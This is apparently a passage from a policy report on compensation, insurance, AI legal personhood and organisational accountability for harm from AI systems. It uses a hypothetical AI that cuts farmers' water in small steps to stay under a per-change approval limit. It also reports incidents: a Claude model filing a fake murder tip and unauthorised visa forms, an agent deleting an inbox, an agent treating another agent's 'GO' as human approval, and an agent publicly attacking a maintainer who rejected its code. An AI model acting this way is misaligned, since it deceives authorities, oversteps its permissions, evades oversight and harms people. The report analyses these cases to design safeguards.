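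### Nuclear power and oil tankers

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, directed claims to the plant operator's insurance, and provided government money for losses above that coverage. Oil tankers have a similar international system. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size, and victims generally cannot sue the crew or the charterer. An international fund, financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, pays for damage above the shipowner's limit.

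| | Nuclear accident in the United States | Tanker spill in a member country |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's or owner's insurance | $500 million per site | Up to about $125 million for the largest ships |
| Contributions from the industry | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all | Brings the total to about $280 million, or about $1 billion in countries that joined a supplementary fund |
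| Losses above that | Congress has promised to consider further compensation | Victims share what there is |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the nuclear industry's contribution at about $13 billion, but that figure predates an increase in the amount per reactor. The dollar amounts for tankers are approximate because the treaties state them in the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

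Both systems have a ceiling. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the American nuclear ceiling as the most insurance that the industry can obtain. It is well below the cost of the worst accidents, since compensation for the Fukushima disaster of 2011 has passed $70 billion. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, expected claims exceeded the available money by so much that the fund at first paid only 15 percent of each approved claim. The supplementary fund followed a few years later. A ceiling makes the risk insurable, but it is also a deliberate return to Shavell's problem, because the operator has no financial reason to worry about harm above it.

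The nuclear system makes up for some of this through inspection. Insurers visit each site and add a surcharge to the premium if they find poor engineering, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these surcharges correlate with the safety regulator's findings. Reactor owners also have to contribute after an accident at another owner's plant, so they have a reason to monitor each other.

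### Could a fund pay people who had to move?

A nuclear accident or an oil spill happens at a known time and place, which makes it fairly easy to decide who can claim. After Fukushima, people from the official evacuation zones each received about 100,000 yen a month for distress, plus payments for lost income and property. They did not have to prove why they had left, because the government had told them to go. Families who left homes outside the zones got much less.

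In the water case, nobody ordered the farmers to leave. The cuts caused 2,000 of the 6,000 departures, but no one can identify which 2,000. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares compensation schemes for vaccines, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage as models for AI. Private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and losses easy to count. It works worst for harm that is complex, slow and spread out, as displacement by an AI system is likely to be.

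A fund can nevertheless do things that courts refuse to do. The American vaccine injury programme, funded by a tax on each dose, presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in its table and appears within the time limit. A fund for automated decisions could similarly presume that a water cut had harmed everyone in the district. If the cuts caused a third of the 45 million in farm and relocation losses, the fund could pay out 15 million, or 500 for each of the 30,000 residents. Some would get too much and others far too little, but they would be paid within months and would not need to hire an expert on migration. A fairer version would pay according to how much water each farm had lost.

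The oil fund also pays for pure economic loss, the type of loss that defeats most of the farmers' claims in court. A fisherman or hotel owner can recover lost income without owning anything the oil touched. The fund considers how near the business is to the spill, how much it depends on the affected coast, whether it has other sources of income, and whether it is integral to the local economy. An irrigated farm would do well on each of these tests.

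Channelling claims to one party would also help, since the farmers would know to claim from the authority without investigating who trained the model. But it can protect the vendor and developer from the consequences of their own mistakes, so the authority would need a right to recover money from them afterwards.

Deciding who contributes would be harder. Reactors and tonnes of oil are easy to count and bear some relation to the danger. A levy on computing power or revenue would charge a homework helper and a system that controls irrigation gates at the same rate, and it would not reward anyone for capping a running total. Tran also asks why taxpayers should back private AI risks when the technology, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. That objection is much weaker in the water case, because the deployer is a public body and the public already pays for its mistakes.

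### What insurers are doing about AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered AI losses they had never priced. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers faced the same problem with "silent cyber" twenty years ago and responded by excluding cyber losses from standard policies and selling separate cover for them.

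In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, defined as any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Verisk, which owns ISO, also offers a version that removes only advertising injury and another for finished products and completed work, as Jergler reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

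*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state insurance filings by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so the count does not show how many customers have one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that this number might not be clear until policies come up for renewal. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers applied to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

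The exclusions could easily apply to the water system. If the developer's model can write text or code, it may count as generative AI, even though the vendor uses it to adjust gates. Rosanes notes that the exclusions apply to any claim arising out of the AI, however small its part. The vendor could therefore lose its 5 million of cover for dead trees. General liability policies cover injury and property damage, so the policy would probably not have covered most of the farmers' lost income anyway.

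Other insurers are selling AI cover separately. PYMNTS lists policies from Munich Re and several startups, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organisation for risks that include autonomous agents. In November, Cowbell announced a standalone AI agent liability policy for smaller firms (Rosanes, 2026). Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

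*Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) describes an insurer that now covers the voluntary shutdown of an AI system. This could lead operators to stop a system sooner, because they have less reason to wait for more evidence when they are insured against the loss from halting it. Covering regulatory penalties could have the opposite effect, because a fine deters less when the insurer pays it.

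Insurers have good reasons to be nervous about AI agents. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. The agent's actions and the reasons for them were difficult to reconstruct because it left few records and does not always behave the same way. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, and colleagues add that agents improve too quickly for past losses to predict future ones. They also point out that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could cause losses for many customers at once.

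Insurance relies on most customers not having a disaster in the same year. Suppose 20 water authorities use the same AI system and each pays the fair premium of 1.2 million a year, giving the insurer 24 million. If a flaw in the system causes losses at all 20 during one drought, the total comes to 1.2 billion, or 50 years of premiums.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they pool incident data, agree on standards and test the systems themselves. At least the lead author's employer has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but testing is the right remedy for the problem Shavell identified, since it lets an insurer observe directly how much care the insured takes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already combines standards, audits and insurance, and prices its policies by how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). Insurance Thought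 Leadership objects that test results are not independent when the insurer does the testing. For now, a law requiring every vendor to carry 60 million dollars of cover might effectively ban small vendors, because the largest policy on PYMNTS's list covers only 50 million.

### Making the AI system the defendant

If the people behind an AI system can't pay or can't be found, the law could let victims sue the system itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in the same resolution, but those ideas received much less attention.

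In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They argued that the proposal rested on an exaggerated view of what robots can do. In their view, a robot could not have the legal status of a human being without acquiring human rights, and it could not have the status of a company because a company acts through people. They also warned that the change would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The European Commission did not take up the proposal, and in 2020 the European Parliament, which had raised the idea, said that AI systems have no legal personality.

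Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as needed. An AI system could be sued and make contracts without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They care whether people can identify the system, communicate with it and impose consequences on it, and see no use in asking what it really is.

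In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that the law already has two different kinds of person and that mixing them causes confusion. A company is a "fictional" person, which the law creates to organise relationships between people and can also abolish. A human being has a legal identity, which the law recognises but does not create, and which brings rights such as freedom from slavery. They tentatively favour legal identity for some advanced future systems, but think the law can manage by treating present systems as objects.

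Whether a system has fictional personhood or legal identity matters for compensation. A system with only fictional personhood might be little more than a named compensation fund. If it had legal identity, a court that ordered its deletion might be taking a life, and the court would have to weigh the farmers' claim against the system's own rights. Anyone who mainly wants victims to be compensated should therefore prefer fictional personhood or no personhood at all.

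Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids public bodies to recognise AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as persons. These laws probably block less than they seem to. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets people create a legal person run by software, by setting up a company whose operating agreement leaves all decisions to the software.

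### The agent that nobody owns

The best argument for legal personhood concerns an agent with no traceable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. Volunteers around the world wrote its code, so there is no obvious developer to sue either. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes building similar agents, which would have their own digital wallets and identities and buy computing power with cryptocurrency they had earned.

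Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a ship. If a ship causes damage and its owner is hiding behind foreign companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. A court could likewise seize an agent's money and shut down its software. This would be an improvement for victims who would otherwise have nobody to sue.

But courts can arrest ships without treating them as people. Alexander and colleagues explain that suing a thing is a way to reach an absent owner's property. They mention an 1828 American case in which the defendant was 422 casks of wine. Lawmakers could give courts the same power over an AI agent's money and servers and still treat the agent as a thing.

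The practical difficulty is seizing an AI system's assets. A court can seize a ship when it comes into port, but a digital wallet may be useless to it without the key. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on certain programs belonging to Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could change or control them and so they were not anyone's property. Making the programs legal persons would not have given a court control over them. Courts would probably achieve more by ordering hosting companies to switch an agent off and cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze its funds.

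Legal personhood also doesn't give an agent money to pay for harm, and Xu acknowledges that agents begin with no assets. If people have to supply the money, lawmakers could require them to insure the agent or pay into a fund without making it a person. An agent that had saved 50,000 would have Shavell's problem in an extreme form, since it could lose no more than 50,000 even if it caused a loss of 60 million.

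Xu also concedes that nobody can meaningfully fine or imprison an agent. That may be slightly too strong, since an agent that pursues money might well act to avoid fines, though it might do so by hiding its money or moving to servers abroad. A fine deters a company because managers and shareholders lose something and can change how the company behaves. If an agent has no such people behind it, taking its money does little besides compensate victims.

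The most serious objection to personhood is that it would let an agent's makers shift liability to the agent. A New York taxi case, Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966), shows how this could work. A man hit by a cab sued Carlton, who had divided his fleet among ten companies. Each owned two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make Carlton personally liable.

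A vendor could do the same with AI by making each water system a separate legal person with 1 million in its account. If one of them caused a loss of 60 million, the vendor would owe nothing and 59 million would remain unpaid. The law could address this by requiring each system to hold enough money or insurance and by keeping the humans liable as well. Victims would then rely on compulsory insurance and human liability, and the system's personhood would add very little. For an agent with a known maker or user, personhood would probably leave victims worse off.

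### Payment without an explanation

Insurance and compensation funds can pay victims quickly because they do not wait for anyone to establish who was at fault. Tran treats this as an advantage where many companies contributed to a system. But paying without establishing fault also means that victims may never learn what happened.

Congress set up a compensation fund within two weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It paid out about $7 billion, and 97 percent of the families of those killed accepted its money, giving up their right to sue the airlines. Fewer than a hundred families went to court instead, some because they wanted to know how the hijackers got through airport security. All those cases ended without a trial. The fullest public account came from a separate commission that victims' families had campaigned for.

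A common fund could likewise pay the farmers 500 each without anyone explaining why the system had chosen their district. It would also leave the retribution gap open, since nobody in particular would have been found at fault. Unless the fund charged the authority more after the disaster, the authority would have no financial reason to change its 5-point rule.

A compensation fund can require more information than a claim form contains. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. An insurer would use the report to set premiums but might prefer to keep it from competitors and claimants. Lawmakers could make publication a condition of any public backstop, so that an authority whose losses the public covers must disclose what went wrong.

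## Assigning responsibility inside an organisation before harm occurs

An organisation can decide who will answer for an AI system before it switches the system on. This is easier than deciding after harm has occurred, when everyone involved has a reason to say that monitoring the system was someone else's job.

### A named owner

The water authority should have named one senior person to answer for whatever the system did, including anything it did without a human order. That person, perhaps the director of operations, needs the power to set the system's limits, pay for an alarm, delay the launch and switch the system off. A data scientist may understand the model better, but could not have stopped the authority from using it.

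A committee is a poor substitute for a single owner, because each member can reasonably assume that another is checking the totals. The owner also needs a named deputy with the same authority, since a ten-week run of cuts can easily begin while the owner is on holiday.

The owner has to explain any bad result, though they are not automatically to blame for it. They can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody had asked them to look.

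### Written limits

The owner should state in writing what the system may do, either by listing what is forbidden or by listing what is allowed and forbidding everything else. The second approach is usually safer, as an incident at the AI developer Anthropic shows.

In a July 2026 test by Anthropic, a Claude model browsing public websites submitted an invented tip through a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). AFP, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything and sending destructive input. *Anthropic’s AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police*, from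 the cybersecurity newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), reports that those prohibitions did not include submitting forms. The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators.

Somebody had thought carefully about what might go wrong but overlooked web forms. A short list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have ruled them out without anyone having to think of them. But people often want an agent because it finds methods they would not have listed. For a system that controls irrigation gates, the added safety seems worth losing some of that inventiveness.

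### Approval for the total effect

The authority required approval for any single change of 5 points or more. If it had also required approval once the total reduction since the start of the drought passed 10 points, the system would have needed approval for the fourth weekly cut, which took the total from 9 points to 12. Before that cut, 21 of the eventual 30 points still remained to be cut.

If an official had then allowed a total of up to 20 points, the system would have needed approval again in week seven, before going to 21, making two human decisions in ten weeks. Even if the authority served 20 districts and the system made cuts this fast in all of them, there would be only 40 requests, or four a week. An official could spend a morning on each, unlike an overseer with nine seconds per decision.

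The total has to run from a fixed date, because the system could stay under a fortnightly limit by slowing down. Even at 2.4 points a week, it would pass the 10-point cap in week five. The cap also has to cover what matters to the farmers, because a system could deliver the water too late for planting without changing the total.

If nobody replies to a request for approval, the system should leave deliveries as they are. Approval must also come through a channel that only people can use. During the Hugging Face break-in, an agent that had paused took another agent's "GO" as permission to carry on. A genuine requirement for human approval would have prevented this.

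A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule already requires American stockbrokers to have automatic controls on their total exposure as well as on single orders, and their chief executives must certify the controls every year. The rule did not prevent a failure at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, when faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control linking those orders to a limit for the whole firm.

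### Records, stopping and complaints

Good logs let engineers reconstruct what a system did, but they contain little about the people around it. The authority should also record who set each limit and why, who approved each exception, and what that person could see at the time. The system should not be able to alter these records. Every few months, staff could pick an old decision and try to explain it to an outsider, to check that they could do so if a farmer asked.

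Somebody also has to read the records. BagheeraAltered reports that the false tip was submitted on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.

Staff who have the power to halt a system need to rehearse using it. At Knight, staff trying to fix the problem removed new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse. The water authority could practise on an ordinary day with whoever was on shift, and time the halt. It would also have to decide what the gates do after a halt. Halting the system after five weeks would freeze deliveries at 15 points below the old allocation without giving the farmers any water back, so the authority needs a fallback schedule that people can run by hand.

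The farmers would probably have noticed the shrinking deliveries before anyone in the control room did. They need a complaints officer they can call, who can get the cuts paused while a person looks at them. That officer should report to the board rather than to the system's owner, who has an interest in the system looking successful. The organisation also needs to look at complaints together. The early tribunal rulings against Robodebt each helped only one person because nobody had to act on the pattern. Fifty calls from one district in a week should trigger a review even if each call seems minor.

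For the water case, the division might look like this.

| Matter | Who answers for it | What they might have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the limits | The named owner at the authority | Why there was a limit on each cut but none on the total |
| Letting the total pass 10 points | The owner or the named deputy | Why this district should lose more water |
| Watching the system and halting it | The overseer | What they did when an alarm sounded |
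| Screens, alarms and logs | The vendor | Why no screen displayed the running total |
| Known tendencies of the model | The developer | Whether tests had shown it splitting large changes into small ones |
| Complaints from the district | The complaints officer | How quickly the pattern reached the board |

### The Senior Managers Regime

The fullest model for making named people responsible comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission investigated why regulators had punished so few senior bankers. It reported in 2013 that executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they could not plead ignorance, they said everybody had taken part in the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects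 took part in the murder.

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A regulator has to approve each senior manager. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business they answer for, and larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together. A regulator can then look for any activity that no senior manager answers for.

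A regulator can act against a senior manager under the duty of responsibility if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began. Even so, the regulator does not have to show that the manager ordered the breach or knew about it, so the test is well suited to an autonomous system. An owner at the water authority would have a good defence if they had asked how the limits would handle many small cuts, commissioned a test and read the weekly totals, but not if they had never asked.

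The case most relevant to AI is that of the bank TSB, which moved its customers' records to a new computer platform in April 2018. The failures that followed affected a large share of its 5.2 million customers. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on assurances from the supplier that ran the platform and had not made sure that TSB checked them properly. The owner of an AI system who takes the vendor's word that its safeguards work would be in a similar position.

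It is hard to say whether the regime has improved behaviour. About 95 percent of the firms surveyed for a 2020 PRA evaluation said it had a positive effect, but they were answering their own regulator. Fines against individuals have been rare, which could mean that managers take more care or that regulators seldom pursue them. There are also no similar British banks outside the regime to compare with. The regime has clearly made firms write down who is responsible for what, but in July 2025 the government proposed halving the administrative burden it imposes.

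It's also unclear what counts as reasonable steps for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI systems they answer for.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could deal with it too. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the recording of the victim ended, 85 percent of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening.

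Something similar happens in teams of AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the two software tasks, each team had a manager agent that divided the work among eight coders, which could not message one another.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents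 therefore had to choose between safety and money, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured which they put first.

The other software task was to build a news recommender, with a similar conflict between attracting views and leaving out misinformation. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended news articles that were not misinformation.

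| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a designated safety lead | +26 | +2 |
| Team with a written safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both | +32 | +9 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anybody's code. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although the figures for the lead alone on news and for the group chat on sepsis are too uncertain to show a gain. It did not reliably help to have agents review each other's work, to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or to require coders to report concerns to the manager.

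The gap between teams and single agents varied widely. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model, it was 59 points on sepsis but only 3 on news, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. In a third set of tests, where agents wrote consulting proposals, combining an independent ethics lead with a safety document also worked best, at least for the older model with the clearest gap.

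To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and check whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. This difference accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on sepsis and 16 percent on news, though the news figure was uncertain. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than controlling them, so the percentages do not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

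The results are only limited evidence about human organisations. The agents in a team were copies of one model, with no careers or reputations to protect. Developers also train models to stick closely to their instructions, so a coding agent that ignored a fault outside its own module may just have been following its instructions. People are sometimes more likely to intervene than the intercom experiment suggests. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

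One finding probably does carry over to people. Nobody could fine or dismiss the lead agent, so it seems to have helped because it knew that safety was its job and had the power to act. If the same is true of people, making one person responsible for safety can prevent harm even when punishment is unlikely, and telling all staff that safety is everyone's responsibility may achieve very little. An organisation that runs teams of agents can also appoint a lead agent, but it still needs a responsible human, because a lead agent cannot answer to the farmers.

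### Requiring a person behind the agent

Singapore has turned several of these ideas into official guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, separate from the country's later paper on legal responsibility. The framework recommends that organisations first assess the risks, then limit an agent's tools and access to data, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. It also recommends that people approve significant steps, such as irreversible ones. An organisation could follow that last recommendation and still fail to catch the water cuts, since no single cut was irreversible or looked significant. A limit on the total cuts would have to come from the water authority's own understanding of irrigation.

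Open-source software projects, which accept code from volunteers, have gone further by making human responsibility a condition of contributing. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the rules of six such organisations. LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, calls the human contributor "fully accountable" and expects that person to answer reviewers' questions without consulting the AI. This would be a good test for the water authority too, because an official who cannot explain a cut without asking the system has not really approved it.

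In February 2026 an autonomous agent called crabby-rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and SymPy, an algebra library. Matplotlib bans agents from taking part directly, so a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. SymPy's rules made the human contributor responsible but did not cover an agent acting without one. A participant on its mailing list complained that "no human will be held accountable" in such a case. SymPy received a proposed amendment the next day but had not adopted it by 7 May.

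A rule that "the contributor is responsible" is useless when there is no contributor. Matplotlib's rule worked better because it let the project refuse the code without finding out who ran the agent, but it did not protect Shambaugh from the blog post. A project can also be overwhelmed even with good rules. The curl project, which maintains a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after low-quality AI submissions reached about eight times the normal volume. None of the six organisations limits how many contributions its volunteers have to check.

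### The White House accord and the duty to disclose

The largest AI developers have promised something similar for their own models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

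The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, engage the auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
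| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards that the controls must meet, and try to convene the board committee |

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that they have no deadline. The promises remain voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding" but the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The accord relies on teams and committees, whereas the British regime would name a person. It also covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, which excludes a water authority that buys a finished system.

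Ten days after the signing, the administration took a harder line on incidents. Anthropic had just told it about several cases in which models had used government websites without permission. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that these included 20 visa applications submitted through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them. The cases prompted the October warning from the administration's AI task force that disclosing incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional".

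Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, describes the impact of the cases as minimal and says the company had notified every agency involved. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request. Leaving out the names protects systems that may still have weaknesses, but makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

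The task force wants companies to disclose incidents "immediately", but doesn't say from what point the delay is measured. BagheeraAltered reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it and nine days after the company found it. The police called the nine-day delay unacceptable. EU data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. Measuring from discovery is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it also rewards a company that doesn't look for incidents, so a disclosure rule needs to include a duty to monitor.

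### What contracts can shift

Contracts between the developer, vendor and deployer determine who ultimately bears the cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can claim from another. Neither binds the farmers, who did not sign the contracts, so they can still sue whichever party is legally liable. That party then tries to recover the money under its contracts.

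Suppose a court orders the authority to pay the full 60 million. The vendor has promised to cover losses due to faults in its product, but only up to 2 million, a year's fees. The vendor's contract with the developer limits the developer's liability to 0.5 million. Even if both pay the maximum, the authority bears 58 million, the vendor 1.5 million and the developer 0.5 million. The vendor could have added the running total to its screens more easily than anyone else, but it has only 1.5 million at stake.

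A better contract would make each party liable for what it controls. The authority would bear losses that result from the goal and limits it set, the vendor those from missing alarms, and the developer those from tendencies it knew about and did not disclose. Developers have reasons to resist such a contract. Duball notes that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for investors, and a company facing such claims will want low caps on its liability. Large developers can usually insist on their standard terms, so the risk tends to end up with the party that has the least bargaining power, whatever it controls. A higher cap also helps little if the vendor lacks the money or insurance to pay.

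Some of the most useful terms cost the vendor much less. The authority could ask for notice before the model changes, prompt warning of incidents at other customers, access to the logs, and permission to publish an explanation after an accident. Without that permission, a confidentiality clause could prevent the named owner from explaining the cuts to the farmers.

### Named owners as scapegoats

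A company could name someone as a system's owner without giving them real power, then dismiss them when something goes wrong. The owner would be a moral crumple zone (a person blamed for a system they barely controlled) at a more senior level. The TSB case gives this worry some support because, although Abarca did fail, he is the only individual whom regulators have publicly penalised for the bank's failed IT migration.

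Fear of punishment can also make an organisation less safe, because people hide their mistakes. Aviation has partly addressed this problem. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A water authority could likewise protect an overseer who reports having missed an alarm, while still acting against one who turned the alarms off.

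An owner is much less likely to become a scapegoat if others judge them by the steps they took and the organisation stays liable for the harm. The owner also needs the right to refuse. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. A security owner who could only advise would have faced the same pressure.

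The organisation should also record when senior people refuse an owner's request. If the water authority's owner had asked for the alarm on the running total and the board had refused to spend 10,000 a year on it, the board would have to answer for the missing alarm.
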